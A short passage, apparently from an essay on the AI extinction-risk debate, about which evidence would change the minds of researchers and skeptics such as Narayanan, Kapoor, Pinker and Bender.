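Adamczewski ended by asking people who work on AI risk which argument is crucial for them. Skeptics could answer the same question. Narayanan and Kapoor came close in November 2025, when they said that their view would fail or stop being useful if, within a decade, someone built and deployed systems that do virtually everything people do. Pinker and Bender have not named a result that would change their minds about extinction.
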